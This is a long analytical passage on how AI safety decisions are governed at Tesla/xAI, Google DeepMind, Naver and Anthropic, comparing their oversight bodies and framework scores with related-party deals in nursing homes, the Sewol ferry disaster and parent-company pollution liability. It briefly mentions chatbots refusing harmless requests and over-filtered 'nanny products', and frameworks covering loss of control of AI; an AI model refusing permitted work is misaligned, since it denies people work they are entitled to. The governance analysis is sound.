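If Tesla paid xAI more than $120,000 for Grok, Tesla's policy required the audit committee to approve the deal. The committee would have considered whether an unrelated company could have got similar terms, and how large Musk's interest was. The policy lets it consider other factors, so it could have asked what had gone wrong with Grok that week and withheld approval until xAI explained. But it could also have approved the deal without asking about safety.

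If xAI gave Tesla the model for free, the deal might have fallen below the threshold and never reached the committee. The policy also covers transactions rather than products, so an update that lets Grok control more of the car wouldn't need new approval unless it changed the financial terms enough.

Tesla's board could close this gap without Musk's votes. It could require a committee to approve any AI model from his other companies before Tesla puts it in a car or robot, whatever the deal's price, and again whenever the model gains new abilities. The committee would need engineers, just as it needed bankers for the merger, and the right to test the model itself. Tesla has already given three directors their own advisers and kept Musk out of their discussions when trillions of dollars were at stake, but it doesn't appear to have done the same for a safety decision.

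## Safety bodies at Google DeepMind, Naver and Anthropic

Tesla's board could create a committee to judge AI models before they go into its cars. Google DeepMind, Naver and Anthropic each already have a group with some responsibility for AI safety. DeepMind is Google's main AI lab, and its founders spent years trying to move it out of Google's control. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and says its board makes the final decisions on AI safety. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors.

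The table sets out the current arrangements, as far as they are public.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Naver | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which body judges safety? | Responsibility and Safety Council | Board, or its risk management committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who appoints it? | Google's managers | Shareholders elect the board, which picks the committee | The existing trustees |
| What does it see? | Safety test results for new models | Issues that staff send up to it | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards |
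| What can it stop? | Google hasn't specified | Any release that reaches it | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors |
| Who can override or abolish it? | Google's managers | The board can rewrite the rules | The founders and employees, acting together |
| Has it publicly changed a release? | No known case | No known case | No known case |

### DeepMind's ethics board and its talks with Google

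In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, for a reported £400 million. In return, its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google to promise an ethics board to oversee their technology and a ban on its military use. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave the ethics board ultimate control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) that DeepMind built. All three founders were reportedly members of the ethics board.

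Google has never published a list of the board's members or any of its decisions. In 2015 Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, hosted a meeting at SpaceX that seems to have been the board's first, and Google's co-founder Larry Page attended. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. A few months later he helped found a competitor, OpenAI, and there is no public sign that the board met again. Its strongest reported power covered only artificial general intelligence, so Google could have released an ordinary chatbot without its consent.

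DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for about six years over a separate legal structure, at one point modelled on those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, the Wall Street Journal reported. Instead, a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

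Google had a strong bargaining position in these talks because DeepMind depended on it for nearly all its funding and couldn't easily threaten to leave. In 2019 Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed, and in 2020 DeepMind's £826 million of revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. DeepMind's researchers could resign, though, which may be why Google kept negotiating for so long.

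Google had understandable reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had paid for the research and wanted to use it. An independent DeepMind would also have needed computing power from another company, which might have put it under similar pressure. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned to Microsoft because it needed computing power.

A smaller DeepMind experiment achieved more than the ethics board. In 2016, during a controversy over its access to British patients' records, the lab appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health business. The reviewers could question staff, and they published their criticisms every year. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it was moving DeepMind's main health team into a new Google division. Any safety body inside a single affiliate has this weakness, because the parent can end its oversight without a dispute by moving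 the work elsewhere.

The promise about military use didn't last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had earlier asked for a similar safeguard, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments. Because the founders could waive the safeguard, it depended on their continued support.

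### Who decides whether to release Gemini

Google merged DeepMind with its other big AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The merger brought DeepMind's safety researchers closer to the models that Google was about to release to billions of people, but it also removed most of the remaining separation between the lab and the business. In 2024 the team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind, so the unit that tests the models also runs one of the main products that use them.

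Google's technical reports on Gemini describe an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews models before release. People outside the team that develops a model run some of the safety tests for these reviews. They give the developers only general findings and keep the test questions secret, so that nobody can train the model to pass. This separates testing from development, but everyone involved still works for Google.

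Adding Gemini to Search or Gmail takes further decisions by the teams that run those products. Google hasn't publicly identified a person or committee who can stop a model in all of them at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google's safety framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Most of these products belong to Google itself rather than to separate affiliates, so a release in Search doesn't need another company's agreement.

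The clearest known objection to a Google chatbot came in March 2023, just before the merger. Two employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against launching Bard, Gemini's predecessor, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported that their director removed the recommendation from the document before it went to senior executives. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Google launched Bard that month and called it an experiment.

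If her account of the job was right, the reviewers could describe a danger but had no standing to ask Google to wait. Yet Google had held back an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, for more than a year, partly because of concerns about safety and the company's reputation. The same founders controlled Google throughout, so ChatGPT's success explains the change in approach better than ownership does.

Google also withdrew a feature after release in February 2024. It stopped Gemini from making pictures of people because users had been getting historically absurd images, such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, blamed a lack of thorough testing. Google took about six months to bring the feature back, much longer than xAI usually took to restore Grok. But public ridicule prompted the withdrawal, and there is no sign that the council did.

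Page and Brin together hold about 52% of Alphabet's votes, through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so they would have to act together to replace the board. They gave up their executive jobs in 2019, and for most purposes Pichai runs the company. But Brin has since returned to work on Gemini. In a February 2025 memo to Gemini staff, he complained that Google's products had too many filters and that the company couldn't keep building "nanny products".

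A controlling founder can influence safety work without a vote or a recorded decision. An employee who wanted to add a filter the week after Brin's comments would have known what one of the two controlling founders thought of filters. Brin wasn't asking anyone to release a dangerous model, and chatbots that refuse harmless requests are annoying.

### Naver's board and its founder

Naver's board seems to have more formal authority over AI safety than Google's council. Under Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), the company's Future AI Center discussed the risks of AI systems with different teams. A working group then chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. Naver also ruled out deploying any system that had both a special purpose, such as making biochemical weapons, and a high need for safeguards.

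The board could reject only the models it was told about, so it depended on the working group. The Future AI Center was also close to the developers. It reported directly to the chief executive, and its head, Ha Jung-woo, also led Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Naver Cloud, an affiliate, develops the group's HyperCLOVA X models. Ha would have understood the models' risks well, but he also had a strong interest in their success.

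Naver changed these arrangements in 2026. An AI Safety Center, set up in March, sits under the group's chief corporate responsibility officer and advises the teams that run AI services. In its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, Naver promises that the center will remain independent. The board still makes the final decisions.

Other parts of the new framework are weaker. Naver no longer lists a category of AI that it won't deploy. It requires an impact assessment before the riskiest services launch and more safety evaluations afterwards. Naver checks whether each service meets its safety standards, so presumably one could still fail, but the company doesn't explain what would happen then. The 2024 framework also covered the risk of people losing control of AI, and set a goal of evaluating the most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold.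 The 2026 version includes neither.

Naver changed its approach because it now builds services from several models, including some from other companies. A model might be safe in a shopping assistant but dangerous in a medical service, so it makes sense to review the service as well as the model. Outside models also give Naver's service teams an alternative if the group's own model looks unsafe.

There is no public case of Naver's board or committee delaying or rejecting an AI release. Korean listed companies publish summaries of what their board committees vote on, so a formal vote to block a model would probably appear there. Outsiders can't tell whether Naver fixed problems before they reached the directors, as a good system usually should, or whether the working group never sent the directors anything difficult.

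Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, is a less obvious controller than Musk. Each year the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, names the largest business groups and the person or company that effectively controls each one. Naver has been on the list since 2017, and since 2021 it has been large enough to face a general ban on affiliates owning shares in each other, which stops a founder from gaining votes through such cross-shareholdings.

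The commission names Lee as the person who controls Naver for the purposes of competition law, although he isn't its controlling shareholder. In 2017 he went to the commission himself to argue that no one controlled Naver, but it decided that he had effective influence over the company even though he owned less than 5% of it. He now owns about 3.7%, less than half as much as South Korea's National Pension Service, and has no super-voting shares.

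This makes it much safer to disagree with Lee than with Musk. Lee can't dismiss a director, and other shareholders could vote him off the board. In March 2025, however, he returned as chair after seven years away to help Naver compete in AI, which it was making the centre of its strategy. The founder therefore leads the board that has to decide whether an AI service is too dangerous.

Naver chose to give its board this role. Korean law requires large listed companies to appoint a majority of outside directors, but it doesn't require a dedicated AI committee, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Because the arrangement is voluntary, Naver can drop it, as it dropped the category of AI that it wouldn't deploy.

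### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is a useful contrast because it has no comparable group of affiliates. Its founders don't also control a carmaker or social network where they could deploy Claude, its AI model. Any weakness in the company's safety judgement must therefore have a cause other than membership of a business group.

Anthropic applied to list on the stock market in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, of which only Class A is for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

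| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters and the remaining directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
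| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

On a board of seven, the trust would choose four directors and the founders could choose the other three. With 50.1% of the voting power, the founders would also win any ordinary shareholder vote. They couldn't use those votes to remove the trust's directors, because ordinary votes don't cover those seats. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk can dismiss any director.

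The trust was originally entitled to choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic picked the first trustees, who have since chosen their own successors. The trust elected its first director in 2024, and the directors it chose became a majority of the board in April 2026.

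Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that applied from May 2025, the trustees also received reports on what new models could do and how well the safeguards worked, and they were told of a decision to release a model before the release went ahead. But they could not veto the release. If they thought it reckless, they would have had to persuade the directors to stop it or replace them with directors who would, because a board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The model could have been released before they managed this, unless the directors already shared the trustees' concern.

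The people the trust has chosen know more about running companies than about AI safety. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Drug companies have long experience of testing products before release, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

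The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. According to Mowshowitz, the structure for the listing lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. That makes Anthropic's staff an important check. They know the models well, and many joined because they were worried about AI. But they also own shares, which might lose value if the trust's directors stopped a major release.

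OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may side with the chief executive. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If Anthropic's trust tried to stop the founders, the founders could also appeal to staff, who have a formal vote that OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023.

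Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special voting power ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust would then have much more influence, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company. Until then, the founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has a modest, roughly equal stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give that away and still have 50.1% of the votes.

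As Anthropic's founders give their shares away, they will share less in other investors' losses, which weakens Goshen and Hamdani's case for founder control. But they will also gain less personally from rushing out a model, which may matter more for safety decisions. Having seven founders also helps, because a reckless founder would need support from others to control the Class F vote, unless their agreement gives someone special powers.

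There is no public example of Anthropic's trust changing a release. In April 2026 the company limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The decision was cautious and costly, but there is no sign that the trust prompted it. Anthropic had also delayed its first chatbot in 2022, before the trust existed. Both cases suggest that founders can be cautious, but they are weaker evidence that trustees can restrain them.

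In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The previous policy had promised to consult the trust about such changes, so the trustees presumably knew about this one. Whether they objected is not public. They may have agreed with the company that a pause by one developer achieves little while others continue. Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that Anthropic won't slow its development alone and considers AI that helps to build better AI essential to its business. Anthropic therefore has strong commercial reasons to continue development, even though it has no sister companies and its trustees don't own its shares.

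### What the framework scores measure

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared the written safety policies of twelve AI developers. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Each of these four areas had equal weight.

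A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if its information was decent but incomplete, and up to 100% if its detail was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two others then reviewed every score for consistency. The researchers published their reasons and the passages behind them, so developers can challenge particular judgements.

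The table gives their scores for the three companies and for OpenAI, which shared the highest score for board oversight.

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Board-level risk committee | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |

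Naver scored 90% for writing that its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions, although its overall score was the second lowest of the twelve. OpenAI got the same 90% for a fuller description, in which a board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Naver scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and the board, so its directors had the final say without much assurance that they would hear about a problem.

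Anthropic's 25% score for board committees, by contrast, understates its oversight. Its board received safety reports and approved changes to the policy, but had no dedicated risk committee. The trust received credit under a separate criterion. Someone who saw only the committee scores would think Naver had much stronger oversight than Anthropic, even though Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the board.

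Google DeepMind's governance score is low partly because the researchers excluded technical reports on individual models, which is where Google describes its Responsibility and Safety Council. They had a good reason to exclude these reports, which describe what a company did once and don't commit it to doing the same again. But as a result, a developer with strong internal reviews and a vague policy gets a poor score.

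The opposite error, in which a company can score well for a promise and then break it, is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, despite having committed to share the results. They didn't test whether any board committee had met, read a report or refused a release. They disclose that SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

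Some of the scores are now out of date, even as a guide to written promises. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy before the company dropped its unilateral pause commitment, and Naver's before it dropped the "do not deploy" category. Under its new framework, Naver would probably keep its high score for board oversight, because the board still makes the final decisions. It would probably lose most of the 90% it scored for saying how often it would test its models.

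## Affiliate deals and safety in nursing homes, a ferry company and industrial plants

Nobody keeps a count of the people an AI developer has hurt, so a score for a written safety policy can't be checked against one. Governments do record deaths in nursing homes, cargo on ferries and toxic emissions from factories. Researchers and courts have used these records to examine whether companies do more harm when they pay their owners' other businesses or when their parent companies are shielded from liability.

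### How a nursing home pays its owner's other companies

In 2021, 77% of American nursing homes reported deals with related parties, according to *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024). The home and the related party almost always had exactly the same owners.

In a typical deal, a nursing home sells its building to a sister company and rents it back, so the same people still control the property. The owners may also set up a management company that charges the home a fee. Rent and fees count as costs in the home's accounts, even though the owners receive them.

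Owners have several reasons to do this. Many states base their payments to nursing homes on reported costs, so a higher rent can bring in more public money. A home that reports almost no profit can argue that it can't afford stricter safety rules. And a home that owns very little is a poor target for a lawsuit. Gandhi and Olenski quote a 2003 legal article advising a company with ten nursing homes to split itself into twenty companies, ten for the buildings and ten for the care.

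Tunnelling usually hurts outside shareholders, but these homes rarely have any. The likely losers are taxpayers and injured residents.

### Estimating the hidden profits

Illinois has required nursing homes to report these deals in detail since 2000. Gandhi and Olenski followed 83 homes that started renting from an affiliate and 79 that started paying one for management. They tracked each home from four years before the switch to four years after, and compared the change in its costs with the change at homes that hadn't switched. They used this method, called difference-in-differences, because they couldn't simply compare homes that used affiliates with homes that didn't. The homes that used affiliates were larger and more often in Chicago, where land costs more.

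A home's total property spending rose by $1,744 per bed a year, or 42%, because the new rent was much larger than the savings on interest, depreciation and property tax. If the rent only covered the real cost of the building, the total should have stayed about the same. Management spending rose by $1,124 per bed, or about 25%.

Gandhi and Olenski used these jumps to estimate hidden profit, the part of a home's payment to an affiliate that exceeds the real cost of the service. They estimated that owners kept about 36 cents of each dollar of rent and 42 cents of each dollar of management fees. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 12 to 72 cents for management fees.

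The estimated markup for therapy was only 2 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Officials can check therapy against insurance claims and patient assessments, but it is very hard to measure how much "management" a home has received.

Applied to all Illinois homes in 2019, these markups imply an average hidden profit of about $291,000 on top of a reported $138,000, so about 68% of the industry's profits were hidden. This estimate assumes that the homes' real costs didn't jump in the year they switched, which seems reasonable because the homes hadn't moved or, in practice, changed hands. It also assumes similar markups at the many homes that were already paying affiliates when the data began, which is harder to check.

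In May 2024 the federal government finalised a safety rule setting minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, which industry groups said few homes could afford. Gandhi and Olenski calculated that if Illinois homes had spent their hidden profits on registered nurses, the share meeting the standard for those nurses would have risen from 55% to 79%. They meant this to illustrate scale, since it ignores whether the homes could have found the nurses. In December 2025 the government published a repeal of the rule, which Consumer Voice (2026), a group that represents residents, strongly opposed.

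### Whether residents came to harm

Gandhi and Olenski found no meaningful change in staffing or patients' health after nursing homes began paying affiliates, though their health data were too noisy to rule out sizeable effects on falls or hospital admissions. An owner who starts taking profits as rent may have been taking the same profits as dividends the year before. The result therefore shows that changing how owners took profits had little effect on care, but not what would have happened if they had taken less.

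Other researchers have studied changes of owner or landlord, which are related but different events. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually plan to resell them. *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes* (Prusynski, Humbert and Mroz, 2023) covers sales of all kinds. *REIT Investment in US Skilled Nursing Facilities and the Quality and Cost* (Unruh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) covers investment by property trusts. KFF Health News also made a simpler comparison of for-profit homes with and without related companies.

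| Study | Comparison | Main result | Support for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF Health News | For-profit homes with related companies against independent ones | 4% less staff and 24% more substantiated complaints | Weak, because the homes may differ in other ways |
| Gandhi and Olenski | The same homes before and after they began paying affiliates | No clear change in staffing or health | Good for large changes in staffing, weaker for health |
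| Gupta and colleagues | Patients living nearer to or further from homes owned by private equity | Deaths 11% higher | Good for private equity ownership, but not for affiliate payments alone |
| Prusynski and colleagues | Homes before and after a sale, against unsold homes | Emergency visits up 0.32 percentage points, no clear change in readmissions | Moderate |
| Unruh and colleagues | Homes before and after a property trust invested, against other for-profit homes | Discharges home down 4.8 percentage points, no clear change in deaths | Moderate |

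The private equity result is the most alarming. Gupta and colleagues used data on 1,674 homes bought between 2000 and 2017. After a purchase, homes tended to admit healthier patients, which would hide any harm in a simple comparison. To get around this, the researchers also compared patients by how far they lived from homes owned by private equity. People usually choose a nearby home, and this distance shouldn't affect their health in any other way. Deaths during the stay and the following 90 days rose by about 2% in the simple comparison and by 11% in the one based on distance.

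Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after the purchases. Payments for rent and for the private equity firms' "monitoring" services rose, and interest payments more than tripled. This looks like what critics of affiliate deals would predict. However, the new owners changed the homes' debts, staffing and choice of patients at the same time, so the study can't show how many deaths resulted from the fees. Some patients did slightly better. The method also doesn't fully account for the possibility that private equity firms choose unusual homes to buy.

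Prusynski and colleagues found that nursing homes that changed owners had worse results, but had them before the sale as well. They suggest that a sale may be a symptom of poor care, which is a reason to be careful with cruder comparisons. However, their analysis adjusted for staffing, which could hide some of the harm done by an owner who cut staff. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, describes another study of nearly 3,600 homes in which staffing ratings fell by about 0.2 points out of 5 after a change of owner, while a combined rating of clinical measures rose.

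There is good evidence that affiliates overcharge nursing homes and that one kind of owner increased deaths. A link between the overcharging and the deaths is plausible but unproven.

### The Sewol and the Yoo family's companies

The ferry Sewol capsized off South Korea on 16 April 2014 with 476 people aboard, 325 of them school students, and 304 people died. Na (2014) reported in *Chonghaejin Marine's 'real' owner hunted* that the shipbuilder Chonhaiji held the main stake in the ferry's operator, Chonghaejin Marine, and that Chonhaiji was controlled by I-One-I Holdings, whose major shareholders included two sons of the businessman Yoo Byung-eun.

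Yoo himself owned no part of Chonghaejin, according to a correction in The Maritime Executive's *Religious Sect Defends Legacy of Sewol Shipping Magnate*, but prosecutors said he controlled it.

Several members of the family took money from the group. Character Media's *CEO of Sewol Ferry Operator Sentenced to 10 Years*, International Business Times' *Sewol Ferry Owners' Family Members Jailed By South Korea For Embezzling Funds* and The Korea Herald reported the convictions in the table. The allegations about the second son come from a US extradition ruling, *Yoo v. United States Of America* (2021), and Asia Economy's account of the later Korean prosecution.

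| Who received the money | Which companies paid | What courts or prosecutors said |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo's family | Chonghaejin | The chief executive embezzled millions of dollars over four years and diverted it to them (conviction) |
| Yoo's elder brother | Chonghaejin | He embezzled money as consulting fees from 2010 (conviction) |
| Yoo's eldest son | Seven group companies | Prosecutors charged him with taking 7.39 billion won, about $6.8 million, between 2002 and 2013 (conviction) |
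| Yoo's second son | Chonhaiji and other affiliates | He took about 25 billion won through trademark and consulting deals (allegation) |

In the trademark deals, the second son allegedly registered names the companies were using and then charged them above-market fees. Another US ruling, *In re Extradition of Yoo*, describes an alleged accomplice who was a director of both the holding company and Chonhaiji, and the auditor of a third affiliate. If the allegation is right, the person responsible for checking one company's accounts was helping the controlling family take money from the group.

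Chonghaejin bought the Sewol, an 18-year-old Japanese ship, in 2012 and had it altered to carry more. The alterations raised the ship's centre of gravity and reduced the cargo it could safely carry, as Baird Maritime's *South Korean investigators cite stability and steering issues in Sewol ferry tragedy* reports. On its last voyage, the ship carried 2,142.7 tons of cargo, though its limit was 987 tons, according to *Exploring the Underlying Causes of Chinese Eastern Star, Korean Sewol, and Thai Phoenix Ferry Accidents*.

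According to DW's *South Korea ferry boss gets 10-year jail term* (2014), the court found that the chief executive, Kim Han-sik, had allowed routine overloading and approved illegal alterations. The company's 2013 accounts list 541,000 won (about $500) for crew training and about 60 million won for entertainment.

Inspectors should have caught the overloading, since they only had to compare the cargo with a known limit. But the Korea Shipping Association, the shipping companies' own trade association, checked ferries before departure. According to an article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the association's officials stood trial with staff from Chonghaejin and a cargo company. The court convicted ten of the eleven defendants and acquitted the other, a senior ship inspector.

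### How much of the disaster the payments explain

South Korea's maritime safety tribunal concluded in November 2024 that the Sewol's steering failed, its cargo shifted and the ship was too unstable to recover, according to The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025). The tribunal ruled out a collision. It attributed the sudden turn to the steering gear and not to the helmsman, whom earlier investigators had blamed, according to Asia Economy's *Marine Arbitration Tribunal Concludes "Sewol Ferry Disaster Cause Is Complex Structural Issues"*. A steering fault can happen on a well-run ship, but the alterations and the cargo made this one fatal.

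Many passengers might still have survived, but the crew told them to stay in their cabins and the captain left early. In 2018 a court held the government partly responsible because of inadequate safety measures and a botched rescue, as DW's *S. Korea gov't held accountable for ferry sinking* (2018) reported. Two years later another court assigned 70% of the responsibility to Chonghaejin and Yoo, 25% to the state and 5% to the company that secured the cargo, according to Cho's *Court Orders Yoo Byung-eun's Three Children to Pay 170 Billion Won*.

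The 70% covers the overloading, the badly secured cargo and the failure to help passengers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the family's payments, which no court seems to have calculated. The closest evidence of a link is the trial judge's finding that Kim altered and overloaded the ship to overcome the company's deficits, even though staff had told him about its poor stability. The payments presumably made those deficits worse. But a ferry company can run short of money for other reasons, and even one with plenty of money can earn more by carrying extra cargo, so the payments probably strengthened a motive that Kim already had.

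Yoo's control may explain the ferry company's safety failures as well as the payments. An appeals court cut Kim's sentence from ten years to seven because Yoo had directed his actions, and the Supreme Court upheld the shorter sentence, according to Offshore Energy's *S. Korean Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Sewol-Operator Boss*. The religious group associated with Yoo denies that he gave any instructions about overloading, and he died before a court could try him. If the appeals court was right, the person with the strongest influence over the ferry company's safety owned no shares in it, so a rule based only on shareholdings would not have covered him.

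The 2020 ruling ordered three of Yoo's children to pay about 170 billion won towards the government's costs. But the same court rejected most of the government's separate claims against companies connected with the family, Song reported in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Yoo Byung-eun Affiliates Over Sewol Ferry Recovery Cost*.

### What factories emitted once their parents had more protection

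Limited liability gives a parent company a reason to underspend on safety. Suppose a subsidiary can pay $3 million for equipment that removes a 10% chance of a $100 million clean-up. The expected saving is $10 million, so a parent that must pay the full cost of a clean-up should buy the equipment. If limited liability protects the parent and the subsidiary has only $20 million, the most the group can lose is $20 million. The group's expected saving then falls to $2 million, which is less than the equipment costs.

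A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling allowed a test of this. Some regional appeals courts had made it fairly easy to hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's pollution under the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, while others had required more. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court set a strict standard nationwide, under which a parent would generally be liable only if it had abused the separation between the companies or had itself run the polluting operations.

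The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' emissions in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions from subsidiaries whose parents gained protection rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

The subsidiaries didn't appear to be making more goods, and the groups didn't appear to be moving production between plants. Akey and Appel concluded that the subsidiaries were spending less on preventing pollution. In *Discussion*, a set of conference comments on the study, Sussman (2019) reports that pollution-reduction measures related to production fell by 15% to 17% and that the rise was in emissions to the ground. According to Akey and Appel's slides, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, as one would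 expect from the example above.

This is stronger causal evidence than most of the nursing home studies offer, because the companies didn't choose when the law would change or which regions it would affect. But every plant in the comparison belonged to a subsidiary, so the study measures what happens when a parent gains protection and can't show whether groups pollute more than independent firms. The rise in emissions also doesn't show how much illness resulted, since a 9% rise could do a lot of damage near a town's water supply and very little elsewhere.

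Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes a study with a larger figure, in which each extra layer of companies was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The extra layers may not have caused the emissions, since a group might put plants under more layers because they were already dirty.

In national data on 1,336 nursing homes, Gandhi and Olenski found that renting the building from an affiliate reduced spending on malpractice insurance and claims by 32%. The saving came from cheaper insurance, probably because the homes had less property to protect. The nursing home owners also gained protection from lawsuits, but the Illinois homes showed no clear fall in care. Perhaps staffing was already as low as owners dared to go, or the study was too small to detect a change as large as the one Akey and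 Appel found.

### Evidence that groups and private owners do better

Some studies have found advantages to belonging to a group. *Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures* found that chain homes generally had steadier day-to-day staffing than other homes. A chain may be able to send a nurse from one home to another when someone is ill. But the study compared different homes, so other features of chains could explain the result.

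Private equity's record isn't uniformly bad either. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which it increased the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. They also cite two studies in which homes owned by private equity did at least as well as others during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* links property trusts, which are often unconnected landlords, with 3% higher wages and private equity with 8% lower wages.

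*Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 agencies that changed owners. Three years later, their quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. But much of the rating was based on the agencies' own reports, and hospital admissions and emergency visits didn't change.

The best case for close ownership comes from a study of industrial sites. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel examined how thousands of sites responded when an American regulator made them disclose emissions of more chemicals. Sites owned by private firms improved faster than those owned by listed firms, and so did sites near their company's headquarters. Both groups also cut particularly harmful emissions more aggressively. Many private firms, though not all, are family businesses, whose owners may care more about their reputation in the town where they live. The regulator decided when sites had to disclose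 but not who owned them, so other differences between the firms might explain the results.

Krammer's finding that group members have better social performance than independent firms fits some of this evidence. A nearby owner with a reputation to protect seems able to improve safety, especially when outsiders can see the results. The Yoo family were also close to their company, but what happened on the Sewol's cargo deck was much harder for the public to see than a published emissions figure.

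### What carries over to an AI developer

The liability result probably applies best to AI, because an AI group can divide liability among its companies in the same way. But the effect might be smaller than in the chemical industry. Investigators can usually find out who polluted a toxic site, while someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may never learn which model was used. If a parent company already expects to escape most claims, extra protection from liability won't change its behaviour much.

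The worry about draining a company of money applies less to xAI, because SpaceX has been putting money into it, whereas the Yoo family took money out of the ferry company. A profitable AI developer whose founder had a struggling company elsewhere would be closer to the ferry case.

If a developer buys computing power, software or management from affiliates, regulators shouldn't rely on its own accounts to judge whether it can afford more testing. Illinois could tell that its nursing homes were better off than they reported only because it also collected figures on related parties. Even complete accounts wouldn't show whether a developer that overpaid an affiliate would otherwise have spent the money on safety.

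Owners seem to have left therapy prices alone, unlike management fees, because outsiders could check how much therapy patients got. Safety reviews are currently more like management, because an outsider can't easily tell a thorough review from a perfunctory one. Developers could make reviews easier to check by recording who tested a model, for how long, what they found and who decided to release it.

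The Sewol's inspectors had an agreed limit in tons, but AI testers have no comparable number for judging whether a chatbot is safe. An inspector who has to rely on judgement has more room to give a client the benefit of the doubt, so a body run by AI developers would be an even worse choice of inspector than the shipping association was for ferries.

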